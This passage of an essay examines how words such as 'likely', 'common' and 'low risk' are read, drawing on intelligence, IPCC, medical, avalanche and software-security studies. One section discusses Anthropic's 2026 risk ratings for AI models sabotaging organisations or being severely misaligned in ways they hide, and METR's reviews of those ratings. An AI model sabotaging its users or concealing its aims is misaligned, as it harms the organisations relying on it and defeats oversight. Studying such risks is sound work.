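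American intelligence agencies had trouble separating confidence from likelihood. The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required evaluators to check whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty or confidence. The 2007 version of ICD 203 required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain the basis for it. The 2015 version also forbids them from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst can write that an attack is "unlikely" and, in the next sentence, that confidence in this judgement is low because it rests on a single source.

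One aim of the IPCC's 2010 revision was to distinguish its measures of certainty more clearly, according to its *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010). But the procedure lets authors use a confidence level alone, which leaves readers with nothing else to take as a probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability, but few readers of the reports will ever open the document that contains this warning. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, a commentary on an IPCC summary, argues that a bare "high confidence" after a general statement seems to mean little more than "we think that". *Confident, likely, or both* finds that the marked increase in confidence terms seen in earlier IPCC reports continued in three later special reports.

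Specialists also blur the distinction between confidence and likelihood. Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues (2021), in *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high*, treat "medium confidence" as broadly equivalent to "more likely than not", which turns a rating of the evidence into a probability above 50%. The team, which included a climate scientist, made the comparison to clear up a possible confusion.

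### Do readers follow the scale?

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the IPCC's labels as intended. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and gave a best estimate of the probability the authors meant, plus the lowest and highest values they might have meant.

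The volunteers were split into four groups. One saw only the sentences. Another saw the IPCC's table first and could reopen it at any time. The other two saw a numerical range beside each label, with one group shown the IPCC's full band and the other a narrower range within it.

In the two groups without numbers in the text, 53% of best estimates fell outside the IPCC's bands, compared with 41% in the two groups with them. The table alone helped only a little. For phrases other than "more likely than not", 6% of the ranges people gave without the table lay entirely inside the IPCC's band, compared with 13.5% with it.

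| Label | IPCC band | Median estimate, no numbers in text | Median estimate, numbers in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpreted the labels as closer to 50% than the scale defines them. Without numbers, their median estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" were the same. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Even when the sentence included the numerical range, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was well above 10%.

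The wording of the sentences may explain part of that failure. To get enough examples of each label, the experimenters had replaced "likely" or "very likely" with a negative label in four sentences, and three of these became double negatives. In one, it is "very unlikely" that heat waves and other extremes "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who misses one of the negatives will give a high number where a low one belongs. *Never Say “Not”* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, 2011), a reanalysis of the same data, concluded that negative wording had harmed people's judgements.

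Arithmetic also explains some of the pull towards the middle. The band for "very likely" runs from 90% to 100%, so nearly every wrong answer is too low, including careless ones. In Kucharski's quiz, which used phrases on their own and no climate science, the median answer was 90% for "highly likely" and 5% for "highly unlikely". Those aren't the IPCC's exact words, but the contrast suggests that the difficult sentences strengthened the pull.

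The result has nevertheless held up in much larger samples. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, summarise a 2012 study in which Budescu's group again compared no guidance, a table, and ranges in the text. On average, 21% of best estimates fell inside the IPCC's bands with no guidance, 19% with the table and 30% with the ranges.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) covers 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) puts the total at almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, either with access to the IPCC's table of likelihood labels or with the numerical range beside each label. In every sample, participants took the labels to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

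The share of estimates that fell within the IPCC's bands rose from 27% with the table to 40% with the numbers in the text, so most estimates were still outside the bands. The gain was largest for the extreme labels, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". Readers of different languages also interpreted the labels more similarly when the numbers were in the text, which matters for a report that governments read in translation.

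### Where to put the numbers

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the ICD 203 scale. Their 924 participants, just over half of them Australian, came from a pool of people who had asked to hear more about a research project. They read eight statements from US intelligence reports in one of four formats and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate for each.

The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official band, as a share of the total distance the two covered. If a participant read "very unlikely" as 1–15% and the band is 5–20%, the two share the 10 points from 5% to 15% and together cover the 19 points from 1% to 20%:

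$$\text{overlap} = \frac{15-5}{20-1} \approx 53\%$$

The score is negative when the ranges don't touch, so it penalises a wild misreading more than a near miss.

| Format | Participants | Average overlap with the band | Best estimates inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 236 | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the full table | 231 | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the mouse is over the label | 225 | 40% | 65% |
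| Range in brackets after the label | 232 | 66% | 82% |

Brackets raised the overlap by 34 points, the link by 7 and the mouse-over by 8. The link and mouse-over seem to have helped less mainly because many people didn't use them. Only 47% of those with the link ever opened the table, and they opened it for an average of two of the eight statements. In the mouse-over group, 46% reported using the feature, for an average of 4.5 statements.

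Among people who used the mouse-over at least once, the overlap was 49%. If they read the 3.5 statements they didn't check as the label-only group did, their overlap on the statements they checked would have been about 62%, close to the result for brackets. This is a rough estimate, and people who check may be more careful readers, but it suggests that a range works about equally well in brackets or in a mouse-over once someone has read it.

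The test was an easy one for bracketed ranges, because participants could copy the range in front of them. Even so, 18% of best estimates fell outside it. The test also doesn't show whether seeing "very unlikely (5–20%)" changes a reader's decisions.

People also read negative labels much less precisely than positive ones in this experiment, a difference that was doubtful in Kucharski's data. Best estimates had a standard deviation of about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and 13 for "likely" and "very likely".

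Readers matched ICD 203's bands far more often than they had matched the IPCC's, even without help. Wintle and colleagues think the separate bands are less confusing, since a reader who sees "likely (>66%)" may not realise that it includes 99%. They also cite Harris and colleagues, who found that people's estimates were less drawn to the middle when a band showed both ends, as in "66–100%", than when it showed only one. The statements and participants also differed between the experiments, so they can't isolate the effect of the scale.

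### Cut-offs and everyday meanings

A small change in probability can look large when it crosses a boundary on the scale. If a forecast slips from 67% to 65% between two reports, the IPCC label drops from "likely" to "about as likely as not". Mastrandrea and colleagues allow the boundaries to be "fuzzy", which gives authors some latitude but leaves readers less sure which probabilities "likely" excludes. Printing both numbers would show that little had changed.

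Some critics think the bands are too fine for human judgement. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former intelligence analyst argues for four bands instead of seven, and recalls debates over "likely" versus "very likely" that would have made no difference to the customer. But Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters can accurately distinguish nine to twelve levels, although people asked for their own words usually produce only five or six. The analyst's proposal also uses "possible" for 30–50%, though readers disagree about the meaning of "possible" more than that of almost any other likelihood word.

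The former analyst's more worrying complaint is that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the ICD 203 framework, even though the directive requires it. This is one person's recollection. But "likely" and "unlikely" are ordinary words as well as official labels, so a reader can't tell whether an analyst chose them from the scale or out of habit.

An official definition doesn't change what a word means to everyone else. ICD 203 lets analysts call a 43% chance "unlikely", but when Wintle and colleagues asked people what the word meant without any context, the average best estimate was 22%. An analyst who follows the rule can therefore leave readers with a figure about half the one intended. Teigen adds that scales assume two possible outcomes. If everyone in a raffle holds one ticket, they all have an "even chance" of winning, even though that chance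 isn't 50%. IPCC reports also still use "can" and "could", which the scale doesn't define.

One remedy is to base each word's numerical range on how people already use the word. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built such scales in two ways in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. The first method asks people for the number that best matches each label and sets the boundary between neighbouring labels at the number chosen equally often for both. The second uses membership functions, curves that show how well a label fits each number, and sets the boundary where both labels fit equally well. Both climate readers and intelligence analysts understood these scales better than the official ones.

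Budescu reports that the researchers derived cut-offs for the climate labels from American answers and tested them on British and Australian ones. About 40% of readings matched the new bands, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Printing the IPCC's own numbers achieved roughly the same gain in the 2014 study. Budescu recommends both using separate bands and giving a range after every label, which authors may narrow when they know more, as in "likely (65–75%)".

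A scale based on how readers interpret likelihood words may have no label for a 1% risk, because people's average interpretations of the strongest words are fairly moderate. Wintle and colleagues suggest that organisations that deal with very rare events may need to reserve some words for the ends of the scale. Readers would then have to learn what those words mean, or see the number.

### The missing label above 50%

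The IPCC's standard scale has no separate label for a probability just over one half. A finding at 60% gets the same label as one at 40%, "about as likely as not". The 2007 assessment used "more likely than not" for anything above 50%, but the 2010 guidance moved that term to a footnote and made it optional.

Lloyd and colleagues want to bring back the label "more likely than not" because it matches what a claimant has to show in most civil cases in the United States and other common-law countries. A scientist who keeps to the standard labels can tell a court that a finding meets that test only if its probability is at least 66%.

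Their main example is a study by Knutson and colleagues on whether tropical cyclones have become stronger. When the researchers used a conventional scientific threshold to avoid false alarms, they had low confidence that human activity had affected cyclone intensity in any ocean basin. When they judged only by the balance of evidence, ten of the eleven authors concluded that the strongest cyclones had become detectably more intense worldwide, and eight concluded that human influence had contributed.

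Lloyd and colleagues accept that a lower threshold produces more false claims, but point out that a higher one misses more real effects. They suggest reporting which conclusions hold at each level of proof. They also argue that ordinary readers already understand "more likely than not" as scientists do. The 2009 experiment gives this some support. Without guidance, 40% of readers' ranges for the phrase lay wholly inside the IPCC's band, compared with 3–9% for the other four labels. However, that band covers half of all probabilities, so it is also much easier for a range to fall inside it.

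### Why not just print the number?

If readers understand likelihood labels correctly only alongside a number, the label may be unnecessary. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a range or distribution without the label when authors have enough information to give one.

Milne, Glendining and colleagues (2015), in *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture*, tested the IPCC's likelihood labels on 64 people who used such estimates in their work, alongside probabilities, confidence intervals and three kinds of chart. Participants thought the labels were a good way to communicate uncertainty, but that they could be misread and gave too little information. They liked box plots best, though 64% of them worked in research organisations and other readers might have chosen differently. The labels were no use for one of the four tasks, comparing the size of emissions,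 because a likelihood label has to describe an event and the estimates were amounts. The estimates had margins of roughly −60% to +100%, and the researchers could only call them "very uncertain".

A numerical range can express disagreement among experts and show how much of it there is. People usually defend labels on the grounds that an exact number implies more knowledge than the experts have. Budescu and colleagues explain that the IPCC chose words partly because its authors disagree and the sources of uncertainty are hard to measure. But they suspect that readers' interpretations of a label often vary more than the experts' opinions do, in which case the label adds more vagueness than it represents. When the experimenters printed narrower ranges, readers' own ranges for "very likely" shrank from 23 points to 11.

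Analysts' resistance to numbers can fade with practice. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial from 2004 to 2011 in which Barnes, who worked in a Canadian intelligence unit, had analysts put a score out of ten beside each label, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Some objected at first that numbers, especially percentages, would look scientifically calculated. Barnes reported that they got used to the scores, and that the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgements.

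The 2009 and 2014 experiments and the one by Wintle and colleagues support adding a numerical range to a label. They can't show whether the label is worth keeping once the range is there, because none of them included a group that saw numbers alone.

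## Words for frequency, severity and level of risk

The European Union recommends that medicine leaflets use five terms for how often side effects occur, each defined by the share of patients affected. The last column below applies the same cut-offs to the coding assistant's 600 test runs.

| EU term | Share of patients affected | Failures in 600 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 60 or more |
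| Common | 1% to just under 10% | 6–59 |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to just under 1% | 1–5 |
| Rare | 0.01% to just under 0.1% | Less than 1 |
| Very rare | Under 0.01% | Less than 0.1 |

Deleted files would be "uncommon" with the new model, which failed in 5 of 600 runs (0.83%), and "common" with the old one, which failed in 10 (1.7%). One more failure would have made them "common" with the new model too, so the two words make the improvement sound clearer than it is. The 95% confidence interval for the new model's failure rate is about 0.3% to 1.9%, so the test results aren't enough to tell whether the true rate is above or below 1%.

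The test couldn't have justified "rare" either, even if the model had never failed. When a test of $n$ runs produces no failures, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$. For 600 runs, that is 0.5%, which counts as "uncommon". The company would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to rule out anything more frequent than "rare", and about 30,000 to claim "very rare".

The right term also depends on what the writer counts. The EU terms count patients, not pills. Suppose a developer gives the assistant 100 tasks, and each run carries the same independent 0.83% chance of a deletion. The chance of at least one deletion is then

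$$1-(1-0.0083)^{100}\approx 57\%$$

The fault is "uncommon" per run and "very common" per developer, and both labels are correct.

### What patients take the terms to mean

Patients who see only the EU term for a side effect's frequency tend to greatly overestimate how likely the side effect is. Knapp, Raynor and Berry tested two of the terms in a 2004 trial with 120 adults taking statins and attending a cardiac rehabilitation clinic. Some read the term and others read the percentage, and they then estimated how likely the side effect was.

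| Side effect | Actual rate | Average estimate from the term | Average estimate from the percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | 2.5% | 34.2% ("common") | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis | 0.04% | 18% ("rare") | 2.1% |

Even the people who saw the percentage overestimated the risk. Averages exaggerate the overestimate when the true rate is close to zero, because nobody can guess below zero and a few very high guesses pull the average up. But that applies to both formats, so it doesn't explain why people who saw the words overestimated the risk by so much more. The words also gave people a more negative view of the medicine.

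Schneider and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2022 study by Shoots-Reinhard and colleagues, in which people overestimated the risk of side effects from COVID-19 vaccines when they read standard terms such as "common" or "very rare" without numbers.

The scale itself probably causes much of the trouble. Four of its five terms lie below 10%, and "common" starts at 1%, but few people in conversation would call something common if it affected one person in fifty. Nationality may matter too. Navarro, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Differences in Interpretation of Words Essential in Medical Expert-Patient Communication*, mention that people in different countries probably understand such descriptions slightly differently.

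A label can understate a failure rate by an official definition and still lead a reader to overestimate it. Under the EU's definition, "rare" is too low for the assistant's failure rate, since 0.83% is more than eight times the upper limit. But if the manager reads "rare" as the statin patients did, she'll expect about 108 failures in 600 runs instead of 5. Those patients were thinking about their own health, so the figure may not carry over to software.

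Adding the number helps if its format is easy to compare. Schneider and colleagues think frequencies such as "8 in 1,000" may work better than percentages for risks below 1%, because percentages that small need decimals. They advise against the "1 in x" form for comparisons, because some readers take the bigger denominator for the bigger risk. If an old model failed in 1 run in 60 and a new one in 1 in 120, a hurried reader could conclude that the new one is worse. Using the same denominator for both, as in "10 in 600" and "5 in 600", avoids this.

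### The same word for a worse outcome

People read a probability word differently in different contexts, but the 1986 experiments on medical sentences couldn't show how much of this was due to an outcome's rarity and how much to its severity. In 1990, Weber and Hilton separated the severity of a medical condition from its *base rate*, meaning how common it is. They confirmed that people read a probability word as a lower number when the condition is rare. After accounting for base rates, they also found that people tended to read the same word as a higher probability when the outcome was worse, which psychologists call the *severity effect*.

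The effects of severity and perceived frequency usually oppose each other, because grave conditions tend to be rare. A comparison of a mild and a grave illness can therefore show a higher number for either one, depending on which effect is stronger. To isolate severity, an experimenter has to change how bad the outcome is without changing how common people think it is.

Later researchers disagreed about why severity changes how people interpret probability words. Bonnefon and Villejoubert argued in 2006 that the cause is politeness. When a doctor says that a patient will "possibly" go deaf, the patient may suspect that the doctor is softening bad news and thinks deafness is more likely than the word suggests. Doctors have less need to be tactful about insomnia, so people take "possibly" more literally there.

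In 2011, Harris and Corner varied the severity of environmental hazards without changing their base rates, and found that people still gave higher numbers for the worse outcomes. They proposed a different explanation, that underestimating a disaster has worse consequences than overestimating it, so a reader who is unsure what a word means chooses a higher number.

A small calculation shows how large such an adjustment could be. Suppose a reader thinks "unlikely" could mean anything from 5% to 35%, with every value equally plausible. If errors in both directions are equally costly, her best single guess is the middle, 20%. If each point of underestimation costs $c_u$ and each point of overestimation costs $c_o$, the guess with the lowest expected cost lies at the fraction

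$$\frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}$$

of the way through her range. When underestimating is four times as costly, that fraction is 0.8 and her guess rises to 29%. She hasn't misunderstood the word. She has picked a cautious value from the range it allows.

If the effect comes from politeness, it should weaken when readers have no reason to expect tact, for instance from an automated test summary, but if it comes from the consequences of error, it should persist whoever wrote the text. Harris and Corner's results favour the second explanation, since writers have less reason to spare anyone's feelings when warning about an environmental hazard than when giving a diagnosis. The explanations are compatible, though, and both could apply to a patient receiving bad news.

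In the coding summary, the manager may interpret "a deletion is unlikely" differently when the files are customer databases than when they are scratch files, even though the rate is 0.83% in both cases.

### Avalanche forecasters and "likely"

Writers may also adjust their words to the stakes. People who warn the public about avalanches consider a 10% chance that a skier will set one off alarmingly high. "Unlikely" is the normal word for 10%, but Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) argue in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* that using it for this risk could be misleading or even irresponsible.

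Researchers asked users of Scotland's avalanche forecasts, and 19 of the country's 24 professional forecasters, what three phrases from the forecasts meant. One version of the question was how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche, and the table gives the average answers to that version.

| Phrase | 112 users, average | 19 forecasters, average | Forecasters, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
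| Triggering is possible | 28 | 23 | 2–50 |
| Triggering is likely | 50 | 48 | 8–64 |
| Triggering is very likely | 72 | 72 | 28–90 |

Ten of the 19 forecasters put "likely" at 50% or less, whereas most people put it at 60–80% in other contexts. The two groups' averages matched closely, but individual answers varied so much that a forecaster who writes "likely" to mean 8 slopes in 100 could have a reader, or a colleague, who takes it to mean 64.

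Part of the low reading comes from the form of the question. Other users gave a percentage chance or rated their certainty, and both groups gave higher numbers, which brought the average for "likely" across all three versions to 59%. The forecasters saw only the version about slopes. But that can't be the whole explanation, since forecasters also know how seldom slopes avalanche. The official description of a "high" danger level includes "triggering is likely", but one risk analysis that Ebert and colleagues cite puts the chance of triggering at that level at no more than 10%.

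This looks like the reverse of the severity effect, since "likely" goes with a lower number when the outcome is grave. The two findings are compatible if one describes writers and the other describes readers. A writer who fears that people will ignore a 10% chance picks a stronger word, and so uses that word for a lower probability than usual. A reader who doesn't know about this habit, and who is also being cautious, takes the word to mean its usual probability or a higher one. Caution on both sides therefore widens the gap between the probability the writer has in mind and the one the reader infers.

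People misread the danger level itself in another way. The European scale has five levels, and forecasters choose one based on how stable the snow is, how widespread the weak spots are, and how large an avalanche would be. Avalanche scientists intend danger to rise exponentially, by a similar factor at each level. Estimates of that factor range from 2 to 10. Ebert and colleagues asked how likely a person crossing a large steep slope was to trigger an avalanche at each level.

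| Danger level | Users' median | Increase over previous level | Forecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | – | 2% |
| Moderate | 22% | ×4.4 | 17% |
| Considerable | 50% | ×2.3 | 50% |
| High | 70% | ×1.4 | 74% |
| Very high | 90% | ×1.3 | 90% |

Most people spread the levels almost evenly between 0 and 100, so they greatly overestimated the probability at each level and underestimated how much worse each level is than the last. By one estimate, the true probability at "considerable" is at most 1%. Only about one user in ten, and one forecaster in five, gave answers in which each step up was larger than the one before.

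The question's slider accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 100, which made accurate answers difficult. Nobody could answer 0.1%, and five levels that increase by a constant factor barely fit into that range. But hardly anyone clustered their answers near the bottom of the scale, which suggests that the slider wasn't the main obstacle. People seem to assume equal steps when they see an ordered list of levels without numbers.

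### Mild, moderate and severe

Doctors and patients often use "mild", "moderate" and "severe", and pain research shows roughly what range of pain each word covers. In 1997 Collins, Moore and McQuay analysed 1,080 patients from painkiller trials who had rated the same pain twice, with a word and with a mark on a 100-millimetre line from no pain to the worst imaginable. The average mark was 49 mm for "moderate" pain and 75 mm for "severe". But 15% of the patients with "severe" pain put their mark at 54 mm or lower, close to the average for "moderate". The words therefore separate groups of patients quite well but are a much less reliable guide to how one patient would score their pain.

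Clinicians and patients may also choose different words for the same symptom. In 2006 Basch and colleagues compared the grades that 400 cancer patients and their clinicians gave to the patients' symptoms. Most disagreements were of a single grade, which can still be the difference between "mild" and "moderate". Patients and clinicians agreed better about vomiting and diarrhoea, which a clinician can observe or count, than about fatigue and shortness of breath.

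Navarro and colleagues studied how people interpret severity words when no particular patient is involved. They took five phrases, ranging from "not at all difficult" to "impossible to do", from a questionnaire about daily activities after cancer surgery on a limb. Twelve surgeons, twelve physiotherapists and twelve patients each drew ellipses on a scale to show the range each phrase covered. A wide ellipse meant the person thought the phrase was vague.

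The researchers combined each group's ellipses into a membership function, a curve showing the share of people whose ellipse included each point. They then compared groups by how much their curves overlapped, much as Wintle and colleagues did with ranges. Scores run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical curves.

"Moderately difficult" scored 0.70 between patients and surgeons, 0.68 between patients and physiotherapists, and only 0.61 between surgeons and physiotherapists. Surgeons and physiotherapists also had the lowest score overall, 0.51, for "not at all difficult", which sounds like the clearest phrase on the list. Members of the same group disagreed most about "a little bit difficult", and the physiotherapists' answers formed two clusters. Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that twelve people per group are too few for firm conclusions, but the results don't support the idea that shared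 professional training makes severity words precise.

### What a severity label leaves out

Software security has a more mechanical way of choosing severity words. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams, scores each software flaw from 0 to 10. Scores of 0.1–3.9 are "low", 4.0–6.9 "medium", 7.0–8.9 "high" and 9.0–10.0 "critical".

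In version 3.1, an analyst answers a series of multiple-choice questions about the flaw, and each answer has a fixed value. For a flaw that affects only the program containing it, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

$$\text{Impact}=6.42\,[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)]$$

$$\text{Exploitability}=8.22\times AV\times AC\times PR\times UI$$

$C$, $I$ and $A$ represent the damage to confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (someone alters data) and availability (the system stops working). Each is 0 for no damage, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The other four values reflect where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what access rights it requires, and whether a user has to act, for example by opening a file.

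| Flaw | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet can take full control | 9.8 | Critical |
| Someone with an account on the machine can take full control | 7.8 | High |
| Anyone on the internet can read all the data | 7.5 | High |
| Anyone on the internet can shut the system down | 7.5 | High |
| Someone with an account can take full control, but only under special conditions | 7.0 | High |
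| Someone who can touch the machine can take full control | 6.8 | Medium |

The word loses information at two stages. First, the score merges quite different kinds of harm, so a flaw that exposes every medical record in a hospital and one that shuts down its booking system both score 7.5. The bands then merge different scores, so a 7.0 shares a label with an 8.9 but not with a 6.8. The flaw at 7.0 in the table is "high" only because the rounding rule rounds up the sum of its two parts, 6.92.

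Neither the score nor the label gives the probability of an attack, because exploitability covers only how easy an attack would be. Thousands of attackers may target a "medium" flaw in a popular program while none target a "critical" one in a program that almost nobody uses. FIRST uses a separate system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

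Readers also mistook the 2015 processed-meat classification for a statement of probability. Processed meat is in the same category as tobacco, but its risk is much smaller. The World Health Organization's explanation of the decision cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat, compared with about a million from tobacco. It also reported that eating 50 grams a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%. An increase of that size would raise a lifetime risk of 5% to about 5.9%.

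The category gave newspaper readers only a measure of how sure scientists were of the link between bacon and bowel cancer. Readers also needed to know how severe the disease is, whatever its cause, and how much eating bacon changes the chance of getting it.

A label for the *level of risk* usually combines probability and severity deliberately. In its simplest form, it describes expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it does. Suppose one fault in the coding assistant occurs in 1% of runs and wastes ten minutes of work, and another occurs in 0.01% of runs and wastes a thousand minutes. Each wastes a tenth of a minute per run on average, so both could be called "low risk". But the manager may want to insure against the second and put up with the first, and she can't tell from the label which she has.

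### "Very low" and "low" in AI developers' reports

Companies that develop AI have to describe in words the risk of catastrophes that have never happened. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rated four such risks in the February 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026).

| Risk | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI models sabotage organisations that use them | Very low but not negligible |
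| AI automates research and development | Very low |
| AI helps people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| AI helps people make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

The summary table gives no probability for any of these words. Just below it, Anthropic calls the risks "low" for all four, which removes the table's distinctions.

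Anthropic gives priority to forms of sabotage that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, which a footnote explains as, for example, a proportional increase of 50% or more. The absolute size of such an increase depends on the starting level. A 50% increase would turn a 1% chance into 1.5%, and a 0.01% chance into 0.015%.

According to a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from two Claude models in an earlier assessment as "very low but not negligible", meaning that they didn't pose "a significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to later catastrophes (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Readers can't tell from this definition how low "very low" is without knowing what counts as significant.

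Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. An AI model is misaligned, roughly, if it pursues aims or takes actions that its developers would reject. Without numerical bands for these words, nobody outside the company can tell whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold. People who use avalanche danger ratings tend to assume that the levels rise in equal steps, which suggests that many readers would take the change to be a small increase.

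The risk may also have risen before the main label changed. In another assessment from earlier in 2026, Anthropic described the overall risk as "very low, but higher than" before. Readers can at least see the direction of the change from that wording, which "very low" alone would not have shown.

The argument behind the August rating is more formal than the label suggests. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blogger's commentary on the document, explains that Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards. It then breaks each part of the risk into three factors:

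$$\text{risk}=P(\text{misalignment})\times\text{expected harm if it occurs}\times\text{share of harm not prevented}$$

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its headline claims in words. For example, it calls severe misalignment that is widespread but unknown "very unlikely", and says that if such misalignment exists, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If these were numbers, anyone could multiply the chance of misalignment by the chance that the harm isn't mitigated, but there is no rule for multiplying the words. On the American intelligence scale, "very unlikely" means 5–20%, and even a 5% chance of severe hidden misalignment would be hard to reconcile with a low risk of catastrophe. On the IPCC's scale, the same words mean 0–10%. Anthropic presumably has a number much smaller than 20% in mind, but readers can't tell that from the headline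 claim.

Combining evidence raises a similar problem. Anthropic supports the claim that this kind of misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence. Two of them make it "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Four weak assurances can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. Suppose that, starting from even odds, each "unlikely" on its own would mean 20% and each "somewhat unlikely" 30%. If the four are independent, their odds multiply:

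$$\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{3}{7}\times\frac{3}{7}\approx 0.011$$

That is a probability of about 1%. If all four lines of evidence depend on the same assumption, the probability could stay close to 20%. They do share at least one important assumption, that the models can't reliably hide what they are doing. thezvi notes that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The strength of "very unlikely" therefore depends on how much the evidence overlaps, which the phrase can't convey.

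In thezvi's summary, Anthropic's claims together supported "very low", but the company moved to "low" as a precaution because its uncertainty had increased. This makes the label harder to interpret, because the change might reflect less confidence in the estimate more than a higher estimate. Intelligence analysts and IPCC authors have to report the estimate and their confidence in it separately, as Anthropic did in February with "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". thezvi agrees with the choice of "low". The total risk can't be lower than any of its components, and thezvi points out that one of them, the risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned, was already rated "low".

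METR, which has reviewed several of these ratings, agreed that the February risk from automated research was "very low" but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. One fault was a wrong number in the summary of a staff survey, where Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". With only the report, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

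The August rating for misalignment got a similar verdict. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

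In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader who saw only "low" would not learn that the models may have crossed this threshold, which METR thought important enough to include in the same sentence.

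People can also agree on a word while meaning different numbers. Kent's colleagues all approved "serious possibility", but the odds they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%. Anthropic and METR could both write "low" while one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000. For a catastrophe, that difference matters more than the one between "low" and "very low".

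## Words for size and change

A writer could fairly call the drop from 10 failures in 600 runs to 5 either large or small, because neither word refers to a fixed amount. Linguists call "large", "small" and "substantial" *gradable adjectives*, since one thing can be larger or more substantial than another. Most sentences that use these adjectives leave out two things a reader needs to know whether the word applies: a *comparison class*, the set of cases something is compared with, and a *threshold*, the point in that set where the word begins to apply.

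Suppose earlier updates to the coding assistant usually changed its failure rate by about a tenth of a percentage point. Compared with those changes, a drop from 1.67% to 0.83% is large. But if the manager is also considering a rival product that fails in 8% of runs, the drop looks small compared with the gap between the two products. She can't tell from "a large improvement" which comparison the writer meant.

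Some gradable words take their threshold from the end of a scale. "Unchanged" means a difference of zero and "flawless" means no failures, so neither needs a comparison class. When a writer softens such a word, as in "almost flawless", the end of the scale no longer sets the threshold, so the word needs another one.

Software that answers questions about data has to set a threshold for words like "booming". *Sentifiers* (Setlur and Kumar, 2020) describes a program that handles requests such as "which countries are booming?" It first picks the column of data that the word probably refers to, such as income per person. Unless it has specialist knowledge, it then applies the word to every value at or above the median plus the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the values' distances from their median. For five countries with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 thousand dollars, the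 median is 30 and the deviation is 10, so "booming" starts at 40. Without the two poorest countries, the threshold rises to 50, and the country at 40 no longer counts as booming even though its income hasn't changed.

Ten people tried the program, and 69% of their interactions with its interpretations were changes to the numerical ranges, so a sensible default often wasn't what they wanted. The program also failed on "which countries are reasonably doing well", which one participant expected to mean some middle range.

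### What "slightly" does to an adjective

The best-known account of adverbs like "reasonably" and "slightly" treats them as multipliers. Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, proposed that one class of words multiplies the psychological values of another class, and found support for this in data from an earlier study. The fuller version is *Adverbs as Multipliers* (Cliff, 1959). Hersh and Caramazza (1976), in *A Fuzzy Set Approach to Modifiers and Vagueness in Natural Language*, give its formula, which in modern notation is

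$$x_{ij}=c_i\,s_j+K$$

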